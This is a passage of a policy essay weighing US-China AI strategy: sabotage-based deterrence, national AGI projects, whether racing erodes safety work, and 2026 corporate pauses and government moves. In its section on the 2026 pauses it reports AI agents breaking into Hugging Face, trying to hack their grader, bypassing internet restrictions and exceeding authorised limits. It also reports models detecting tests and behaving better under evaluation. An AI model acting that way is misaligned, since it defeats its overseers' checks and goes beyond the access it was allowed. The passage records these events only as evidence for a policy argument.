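Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without an exact threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has taken down the power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but would probably be more aggressive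 if it knew that none would.

This is a good answer to the claim that a threat needs a precise threshold, but it does not solve the problem of detection. If hackers shut down the power grid, everyone can see the outage, and the only uncertainty is how the United States will respond. If a country automates its research, its rival may not know that anything has happened. In the legal example, a court can examine the evidence and decide what was reasonable, but the United States and China have no court that both would obey.

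Hendrycks and Khoja also say that most forecasts allow months or years between automated research and superintelligence, which would give a rival time to act. They add that if the two governments still misunderstood each other, a first act of sabotage would show that one of them thought the other had gone too far. For this to work, the victim would have to recognise it as sabotage.

Abecassis would rather move the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centres, which foreign governments could monitor more easily. He accepts that this would delay some of the benefits of AI, because it would prevent advanced development altogether. It would also threaten data centres that companies built for ordinary customers, so it would be much harder to agree on.

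Mazarr expects the transition to superintelligence to happen in many small steps. AI would become very good at some tasks long before others, and scientific discoveries would take years to test and turn into products. If he is right, there may be no moment when one country is about to dominate the other, and a rival would have less reason to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could quickly turn a lead of a few months into an enormous one. They and Mazarr disagree mostly about how fast an intelligence explosion would be, which evidence about deterrence cannot settle.

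### Whether sabotage would stop the work

AI projects are easy to damage, and Hendrycks and Khoja add that a powerful state could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. But stopping a project is harder than damaging it. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference and restore a copy saved before it began. The Stuxnet worm, which Abecassis counts as a success for its makers, probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI chips are spread among different companies and sites, and an operator that detected a similar attack could switch off the power before the attack spread.

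Abecassis has also seen the question come up in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which participants play governments and companies. The American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other's projects covertly, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He has not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted development, though he admits his sample is small. Players also know they will not face the consequences of a missile strike.

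A mathematical model by Root supports the same conclusion. In its simplest version, a prisoner's dilemma played once, the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Deterrence fails in this version because both countries suffer the attacks it was supposed to prevent.

Sabotage could also become less effective with use. Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, ask whether a saboteur would run out of methods as the victim discovered and blocked each one. Delaney mentions that China could claim to have hidden malicious code in an American model. Even if the claim were false, the United States might then be afraid to trust the model with military decisions.

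The RAND critics make a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A government loses its project whether the project is abandoned or sabotaged, so it may have little to lose by trying. Suppose the government values superintelligence at 100, the effort of an attempt at −5, and abandoning the project at 0. If sabotage has an 80 percent chance of stopping the attempt, trying has an expected value of 20 − 5 = 15, so the government tries. It would hold back only if sabotage were more than 95 percent likely to succeed.

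The threatening country can change this calculation in two ways:

- It can make the attempt more expensive. If the government had to spend 20 instead of 5 because it needed to protect its data centres, sabotage would have to be only 80 percent reliable.
- It can punish the government as well as stop the project. If successful sabotage came with further harm worth 50, and the attempt still cost 5, the required reliability would fall to about 63 percent.

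Strategists distinguish deterrence by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation. Abecassis notes that they usually consider denial more stable. He thinks sabotage would only delay a project, so deterring a determined rival would also require threats of punishment, which carry a greater risk of escalation.

In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM is useful even against a country determined to build superintelligence, because that country would have to divert money from research to defence. It might also choose less dangerous methods if its rivals specifically threatened automated research. These are real benefits, but smaller than preventing the attempt. A delay of a few months could help if safety researchers used it well, but could do harm if the targeted country skipped tests to make up the lost time.

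### Whether the threat would be believed

For China to threaten sabotage convincingly, its leaders would have to believe that American superintelligence could leave them powerless. Mazarr says most reports agree that Chinese experts do not see superintelligence of that kind approaching, and instead expect a gradual competition in which applying AI widely matters as much as having the best model. *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is rising on Beijing's list of priorities but does not guide Chinese AI developers the way it guides those in Silicon Valley. Delaney says influential people in China seem more doubtful than Americans that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

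Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, even when much less is at stake. They assume that Chinese analysts understand the importance of AI as well as American ones do. They also think ideas about acceptable behaviour can change, since mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. These points make preparation for sabotage quite likely. The decision to attack is different, because China's leaders would have to risk a war over what a technology might do, and the accounts by Mazarr and CNAS suggest they are not yet thinking about AI in those terms. A sudden advance could change their minds, but perhaps too late for a warning to deter anyone.

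China might also prefer to copy the finished American system. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first, so some American analysts evidently take this option seriously. Delaney thinks China's shortage of chips might stop it from competing even with a stolen model. He also suggests that Russia could have a stronger motive than China for sabotage because Russia has little chance of catching up by itself.

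American leaders would then have to believe the threat. As Delaney points out, China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and the United States might mistake a serious one for a bluff. Small acts of sabotage could make later threats more convincing. Even if American leaders believed the threat, they might refuse to back down for fear of looking weak, though they could attribute a slowdown to their own safety concerns.

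The situation is no clearer when the United States makes the threat. CNAS recommends that officials hold an exercise to work out at what point, and by what means, they would try to block a Chinese AGI. American officials can hardly explain a red line to Beijing until they have decided this themselves.

The RAND critics also argue that the threat of sabotage could stop working once a country reached superintelligence, because that country might be able to block an attack. Its rivals would therefore have to act earlier, while the evidence of danger was still weak.

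### Whether a strike would lead to a wider war

Delaney's options between cyberattacks and missile strikes include hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables and repeatedly assassinating leading AI researchers. A nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere is at the top of his list. It would damage electronics across the continental United States and, he thinks, could set AI development back by years. It might work where lesser sabotage failed, but few American presidents would treat it as a limited attack on AI.

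Conventional missiles have a similar problem. Delaney writes that China does not seem able to strike the American mainland with long-range missiles that the United States would know were non-nuclear. American officers would have to decide how to respond to an incoming missile before they knew what it carried. This makes physical attacks on American data centres much less plausible than the escalation ladder suggests. The RAND critics doubt that either country could hit the hundreds of relevant targets without nuclear weapons.

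Cyberattacks are less likely to cause that misunderstanding but are not safe either. Wildeford and Delaney note that the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They describe a strategy in which the United States would promise massive retaliation for sabotage, protect its data centres and hide its progress. They admit that this is risky but do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines. In a comment below their article, a defender of MAIM calls such a promise of retaliation plausible but destabilising.

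Arnold describes how fear of an attack could lead to one, in a spiral where each side expects the other to sabotage it and decides to act first. The RAND critics call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which both governments search each other's work for signs of danger and may misread what they find.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor information and sudden advances could cause a war but, unlike the critics, they think the tension comes from building superintelligence and that MAIM is a way to manage it. The RAND critics had called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this better describes a bid for total dominance, and that a country threatening to stop such a bid is defending itself.

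The reply largely answers the charge that MAIM creates the rivalry, since Chinese leaders who feared that the United States would dominate them might consider an attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But it does not show that MAIM manages the rivalry better than the alternatives. MAIM would have both governments develop better ways to attack AI projects and leave their largest data centres exposed, which might make an attack more tempting in a crisis.

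Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. The United States would also keep up with its rivals, improve its intelligence about their work, and make both its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage. Mueller and David Frelinger have since developed a related strategy, in which the United States would prepare for hostile military uses of AI without trying either to win the race or to slow it down.

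Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work. His plan also depends on gradual progress. If one country were about to gain a decisive advantage, a promise would do little to reassure its rival. MAIM gives more weight to the possibility of a sudden advantage, but its critics have good reasons to doubt that it would work in that case.

### One estimate of the overall chance

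After the exchange with Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney reviewed the arguments alone and put numbers on them. He assumes that the United States is ahead and divides the case for MAIM into three claims:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this a 70 percent chance, mainly because he expects Chinese leaders to become more aware of what AI can do.
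2. If so, China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this 60 percent, since China would have a strong reason to act but might find it hard to take such an unfamiliar step.
3. If both are true, the United States backs down. He again gives 60 percent, because China could do serious damage without nuclear weapons and Americans would very much want to avoid a major war.

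Multiplying the three gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252, or about 25 percent. His figures also imply probabilities for the other outcomes:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose nearly all its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
| China expects it but does not cause a six-month delay | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China causes the delay and the United States refuses to back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |
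| China causes the delay and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |

The total would fall from 25 to about 13 percent if the chance that China attacks effectively were 30 percent instead of 60, and would rise to 38 percent if that chance were 90 percent. Changing only one input cannot make success more likely than not, because even certainty about the second or third claim would raise the total only to 42 percent. Assigning 80 percent to each of the three claims would give a total of 51 percent.

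Delaney's inputs are personal judgements, so the total is only as reliable as they are. The estimate also leaves out the outcome MAIM's supporters most want, in which American leaders foresee an attack and never start the project. Delaney recognises that the three claims would affect that decision, but his second claim covers only delays caused by actual attacks. The table is therefore most useful for judging what happens after deterrence has failed. On his numbers, effective sabotage makes the United States back down in three cases for every two in which it keeps going and may be heading for war with its attacker.

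Delaney treats the likelihood of MAIM and its desirability as separate questions. Someone who thinks researchers will not learn to control superintelligence without a long delay might accept some risk of war to get one, while someone who expects a nuclear war to ruin humanity's long-term future might prefer to let the United States race. Their policies would conflict, because the first would leave data centres easier to sabotage and the second would protect them. Both would benefit from research on verifying an agreement and from better methods of controlling AI.

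### How a sabotage regime compares with an agreed halt

Barnett and Scher think a standoff based on sabotage could keep AI development slow, but they are unsure how long it would last. Each country would have to detect and stop dangerous work within its rival's "breakout time", the time the rival needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If China needed three months to notice a secret American project and two more to sabotage it, China could stop a project that takes six months, but not one that better algorithms have shortened to four.

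Governments could make the standoff more stable by watching each other more closely or by lengthening the breakout time. To lengthen it, they might dismantle data centres, as the naval powers scrapped warships under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. They might also have to delete models that could automate AI research, though Barnett and Scher say it would be difficult to prove that no copies remained. Each of these measures would bring governments closer to the international halt that Barnett and Scher prefer.

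Barnett and Scher rate the risks of four possible futures. "Lock-in" means the world becomes stuck with harmful values or institutions, such as a global dictatorship.

| | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

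The ratings are their own judgements, and they start from the view that superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control. They rate sabotage as better than a national project for avoiding loss of control because sabotage would slow development. But they point out that the United States and China could still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, even if they stopped fearing domination by each other. A sabotage regime that prevented only bids for dominance would not stop them.

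The low rating for war under a halt is harder to accept. Barnett and Scher concede that a halt would be difficult to arrange, and the countries that signed it would still have to enforce it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, wrote in *TIME* that the signatories should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke the rules. A halt could therefore end in the same kind of attack as MAIM. But countries would have agreed on the rules and inspections beforehand, so a government would be less likely to bomb a data centre because of a misunderstanding.

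Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a realistic way to reach such an agreement. They doubt that wary governments would accept a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop cheating, and they think the danger of sabotage would give both sides a reason to set up the necessary inspections. Mazarr fears that threats would make governments more secretive, which would leave inspectors with less to see.

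## Evidence on whether racing makes developers cut safety work

Aschenbrenner thinks a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and make superintelligence safe. His critics reply that a country has to hurry to gain and keep such a lead, and that hurrying uses up the time the lead was meant to provide. Armstrong and colleagues' model of a safety race allows for both effects.

If Aschenbrenner is right, a developer that is clearly ahead should sometimes delay a model to spend the time on safety, and delay longer when its lead is larger. If his critics are right, a leader should keep going, neglect safety work in favour of capabilities, and make its precautions depend on what its rivals do. Nobody has run a national AGI project, so the evidence comes from companies, whose leads over each other are usually a few months. Aschenbrenner hopes for a lead of one or two years, so the companies'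 record is a harsher test than his plan would face.

### How a race could use up the time

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that a country is racing if its choices about AI come mainly from the wish to reach AGI first. Such a country avoids anything that would slow it down and tries to slow its competitors. The case for racing needs four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, controlling it first gives a decisive strategic advantage, a country's security depends on who gets that advantage, and some other country is racing or soon will be. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first grant all four and argue that racing would still be dangerous.

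They borrow a simple model of safety from the writer Joe Carlsmith. A developer's "capability frontier" is the most capable AI it has built or deployed, and its "safety range" extends to the most capable AI it could build or deploy safely. A developer can use tests and forecasts to learn that its frontier is about to leave its safety range, but this is useful only if it can stop. A developer that has ruled out stopping therefore gets little benefit from such tests, which make up much of AI safety research.

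Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of models. If development goes twice as fast, researchers who would have had a year with the newest generation before the next one arrived get six months. Supporters of racing answer that safety researchers need powerful models to study and eventually to help with the work, so slowing AI would slow safety research too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that in a race, researchers would still make less progress at every level of capability. Their argument assumes that a race does not greatly increase the safety work done each month. A race could bring in enough money and computing power to make up for the lost time, but only if developers spent enough of it on safety.

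OpenAI failed to protect its safety work despite having a large lead in 2023, when GPT-4 was well ahead of competing models. That year, the company promised 20 percent of the computing power it had secured to the Superalignment team, where Aschenbrenner worked. It disbanded the team in 2024, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a report that it broke the promise.

Even successful safety research would address only one of the five catastrophic risks they list, a takeover by AI with the wrong goals. The others are misuse by whoever controls AGI, preventive war, smaller disruptions that together overwhelm society, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do what their users want. Reducing these other risks depends largely on laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however good the AI is.

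They then question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage. That may depend on the size of the lead, not on reaching a certain level first. In their example, AI at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one only slightly behind.

They summarise this in four payoff tables, which start with a prisoner's dilemma and end with a trust dilemma. In the third table, a country gets 3 if both hold back, 3 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back. Racing is still never worse than restraint in this table, and is better if the rival races, although they write that it is no longer the dominant strategy. A country has a reason to hold back only in the fourth table, which raises the value of mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. It should then hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is above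 one in three.

The paper warns that only the order of the numbers matters. It adds that extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival, which would strengthen its case. Still, its conclusion depends heavily on whether countries can cooperate. The paper expresses confidence that countries should try to cooperate, but uncertainty about threats of sabotage.

### What the 2026 paper adds

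Rendall and colleagues restate the case as three risks: a rival could win the race, the race could cause a war, or people could lose control of AI. Aschenbrenner suggests that the United States could "cash in" part of its lead for safety, but they reply that this assumes it could either intimidate China into accepting its safety rules or disarm China without unacceptable losses. Like Deogin, they point to the risk of a preventive war and doubt that the American government would use its lead for safety. The Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI, but they see little sign that it cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

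Most of the new evidence in Rendall and colleagues' paper consists of recent events. They cite investigations of several incidents in 2026 in which AI systems broke rules in pursuit of a goal. They also cite OpenAI's own documentation for GPT-6 Astra as evidence that leading models can often detect when they are being tested. If models sometimes behave better during tests, as the paper reports, developers need more time to check them, and losing that time does more harm. But the incidents do not show that racing caused the misbehaviour, and the paper does not measure whether companies facing closer competition do less safety work.

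Their evidence also suggests that the United States has not been racing consistently. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to ship powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to slow its rival would be unlikely to do.

They also suggest that a leader could reduce the danger without slowing down, by sharing its safety methods with rivals. The leader would have a selfish reason to do so, because no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. The United States did something similar during the Cold War when it told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent people from using nuclear weapons without authorisation.

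### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until early 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause training if the company's safety measures fell behind. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original version, published in September 2023, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

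Anthropic dropped the promise on February 24, 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, explains that the company no longer thought it made sense to act alone. If Anthropic slowed down to add protections and others did not, less responsible developers might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy set strict protections by default, which Anthropic could relax if competitors lacked similar ones. The new policy sets a lower default, and Anthropic will add stronger protections only if other companies do the same or if it has a clear lead.

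This is the best evidence for the critics' prediction, because Anthropic, a leading developer, made its precautions depend on its rivals and cited competition as the reason. It also partly supports Aschenbrenner, since Anthropic says it would do more if it were further ahead. But it weakens his case that Anthropic, with some of the best models in the world, did not consider its position strong enough to keep the promise.

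One of the commitments Anthropic weakened was its plan to protect future models against theft by the most capable states, which it now only recommends for the industry as a whole. Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead would be worthless without such protection. Competition between companies may therefore make it easier for China to catch up.

Anthropic also changed the threshold at which automated AI research requires extra care. Previously, the company had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018 to 2024 pace into one year.

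The change was smaller than it first appeared, because the old promise already allowed exceptions. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it do so if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if others did not make similar ones. He accepts that it was easy to get a different impression.

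Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but came to think an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. The company kept its existing protections and began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some models it uses only internally. It also said the old rules had given it a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level. The new reports rely mostly on Anthropic's own judgement, because independent review is required only in special cases.

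### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system grading them. For two weeks afterward, OpenAI paused the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its own account, *Path to Astra*, it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

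OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in a training run got past its internet restrictions. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company had paused all other training of its most capable models with tools. Reuters reported that month that OpenAI had also shelved the planned release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

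These pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop despite competition. But both companies were responding to dangerous behaviour, so the pauses do not show that being ahead had made them careful beforehand.

Anthropic's handling of its Mythos model supports Aschenbrenner better. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, quotes Amodei as writing that the company held Mythos back from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, Anthropic began giving up some of its lead out of caution in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause, and it acted more carefully than its new policy required.

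Holding back a finished model is easier than slowing research. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk thought that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. This would protect people from misuse, but it would do much less to prevent an intelligence explosion inside a company, because that could happen without a release.

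### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

In 2024 Amodei wanted democracies to build AI quickly and gain a clear lead. In September 2026 he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly (Amodei, 2026). The essay links to the letter "Pacing the Frontier", published in July 2026.

He gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, which worried him because more capable agents that behaved just as badly could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of such agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

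He still thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense, because models were then too weak to deceive people or carry out plans. He compares studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. On this view, supporters of racing are right that safety research needs capable models, but developers need time to study those models once they have them.

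Amodei still wants the US to keep its lead. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment and protect American models from theft, so that China does not overtake the US during a slowdown. Aschenbrenner expected to give up part of the lead for safety, whereas Amodei hopes to slow down without giving up the lead. That would require China to slow down too, or export controls to hold it back.

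His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this commitment lets others check what Anthropic does but does not slow anything down. Altman agreed that the industry needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, but the president rejected a slowdown.

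### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's measures, though it still rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reported that the company had moved the start of its next model's main training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models. A new model that advances the frontier would have to wait 14 days before it could help make future models more capable.

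The delay gave Anthropic time to work on security and alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reported that dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, had moved to safety and related work, and more than 100 others were following. This fits Aschenbrenner's argument that a leader will use spare time for such work. But smaller research projects continued, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reported that Amodei expected them to make up for some of the delay.

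Six weeks is also short, though Amodei called it "very substantial," according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He reasoned that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay would use up half its lead. It would use up only 12 to 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month American lead over China, and the country lost less than that because other companies kept working. Google, for example, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

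Outsiders cannot easily check the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume. Anthropic also decides which research counts as safety work and so is exempt from the 14-day wait. The company released new versions of its Fable and Mythos models on November 9, ten days before its shares began trading.

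There is still some reason to believe Anthropic. It had already told investors in its October prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there could have had legal consequences. It also warned them that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue. Independent evidence has begun to appear too. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. According to Reuters, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. That seems close to the company's new threshold for automated research, although METR may have used a different baseline.

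Amodei wants Anthropic to start a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company persuades others to copy its precautions. He writes that this works best for the leading company, but concedes to critics that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic encourages its competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. He thinks the safety improvements don't justify the faster race, because he considers even Anthropic's precautions far too weak.

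### Rivalry with China and rivalry between companies

It is hard to tell which competitors the companies have in mind when they refuse to slow down. Anthropic's reason for changing its policy was that less responsible developers might take the lead, and those developers could be American or Chinese. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments, and Amodei gives the same reason for not halting development.

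Fear of China is also useful to companies that want fewer rules or more government money. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI opposed restrictions on its use of copyrighted material by saying they would harm the United States in the race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the industry promoted the idea of a race, and notes that Scale AI, which Wang then ran, received a $249 million defence contract in 2022. The executives may sincerely fear China, but they also have a commercial reason to say so.

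Competition between American companies is probably a more immediate pressure than competition with China. A company that delays a model for two months could fall behind an American rival long before a Chinese one. Infobae reports that Amodei's second step would require the US government to exempt companies from antitrust law so that they could agree on limits. Such an agreement would be useful only if American companies were pushing each other to go faster.

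Forethought noted that a merger or regulation could help if companies neglect safety mainly because they are competing with each other. If they neglect it because they are competing with China, a national project would face the same pressure, and perhaps more, since the government would have created it to win.

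## What the United States and China have done since 2024

Aschenbrenner predicted that Washington would start an AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and Hendrycks and colleagues predicted that rivals would threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance. By early December 2026, the US government was much more involved in AI than when either prediction appeared, but private companies still owned the laboratories and decided what to build. The second prediction is harder to check because governments have good reasons to hide sabotage and make threats in private.

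### The recommendation that Congress did not follow

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made the proposal that Hendrycks and colleagues set out to answer. Party leaders in Congress appoint the commission's 12 members, who investigate and give nonbinding advice. It published 32 recommendations on November 19, 2024. According to MeriTalk, the top one was for Congress to fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring an Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) capability". The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The Pentagon would give the work its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

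This is close to the version of Aschenbrenner's project in which the companies become contractors, like Boeing and Lockheed Martin. But the commission did not propose merging the laboratories. It wanted the capability but did not ask for a lead that the country could later use to work on safety, which was half of Aschenbrenner's reason for wanting the capability.

The commission also offered little evidence of a race to AGI. It defined AGI as systems that would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what most writers call superintelligence. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* reported that the commission found the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That comparison covers many technologies and does not show that Beijing was trying to build AGI. The headline overstated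 the proposal's standing, since it came from an advisory body, not Congress.

Two commissioners, Randall Schriver and Michael Kuiken, discussed the report with Axios (2025) the following February. Axios found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, and found that the administration and Congress wanted to regulate AI lightly. Congress did not create the programme. The closest it came was a section of the defence act for 2026 that required the Pentagon to form a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI.

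### The Action Plan and the Genesis Mission

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*. Most of the plan is meant to remove obstacles for companies, through fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and more exports of American AI to allies. Officials are also to help developers guard against spies, and to build high-security data centres for military and intelligence work.

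The plan's closest proposal to a national project, and one of its less noticed, is for the Pentagon to sign agreements giving it priority access to commercial computing power in a national emergency. Berg and Ho found that pooling existing chips would be the quickest way to enlarge a training run, and such agreements would make pooling easier. But they are meant for a major conflict, and the plan does not set a goal of building AGI.

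The administration had also just reduced the expertise it would have needed to supervise the laboratories. Rendall and colleagues cite reporting that the dismissal of probationary staff in early 2025 affected most federal employees working on AI, including those working on safety.

The Genesis Mission sounds much more like Aschenbrenner's project. President Trump launched it on November 24, 2025, with an executive order that calls it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy runs it, using national laboratories that include Los Alamos and Oak Ridge. The department is connecting the laboratories' supercomputers to large collections of federal scientific data to train scientific models and AI agents that can test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave officials 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days to show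 the system working on one of them.

Its purpose, however, is to speed up science in fields such as nuclear energy, biotechnology and new materials. The department hopes to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The order also covers semiconductors, so success could eventually help AI developers, but it does not direct anyone to build AGI.

The order also provided no new money. The next month, the department announced a little over $320 million of funding, roughly a quarter of one percent of what the Manhattan Project's most expensive year would cost if it took the same share of today's GDP. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and about 20 other organisations signed agreements to take part, and all kept control of their own models.

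The government has treated Anthropic more harshly than any other laboratory. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that the company let the armed forces use its model Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, then declared it a risk to the military supply chain, and Anthropic sued. The threat to use emergency powers supports Aschenbrenner's view that the state will not leave such a technology alone. But the government also told its contractors to avoid Anthropic, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to gather the best laboratories into one project.

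### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Amodei and Altman were calling for slower development. The president responded on September 29 by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of six technology companies. The companies promised internal controls and outside reviews of their work. The accord is voluntary, so the government cannot use it to stop a training run or see a company's secrets. Of everything Washington did in these two years, the accord least resembles Aschenbrenner's project, although it did bring the leading developers and the president together.

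On the same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new one for Congress. American officials who say their country leads the world in superintelligence therefore mean AI of every kind, including ordinary chatbots. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*, Trump said in late November that the financial regulator would soon make the term mandatory.

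The new name is mostly unimportant, but it could do harm. Under MAIM, China has to distinguish an American bid for superintelligence from ordinary commercial work, which becomes harder if American officials call all of it superintelligence.

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* reported that they answer directly to the president and his chief of staff. Their job is to coordinate federal policy and keep America ahead. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also described a good deal of outreach to consumers,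 religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies.

An intelligence chief now leads federal AI policy and reports to the White House. This fits the loose version of Aschenbrenner's prediction, in which the national security agencies become heavily involved in some form. It does not support the strict version, because the announced duties do not include training models or running a laboratory.

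A month later the Justice Department added its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reported that the task force will work with Clayton to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters. This is some of the government help against Chinese espionage that Aschenbrenner wanted. But prosecutors mostly act after a theft, when convicting the thief cannot recover the stolen model weights.

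### Federal stakes and the argument over nationalisation

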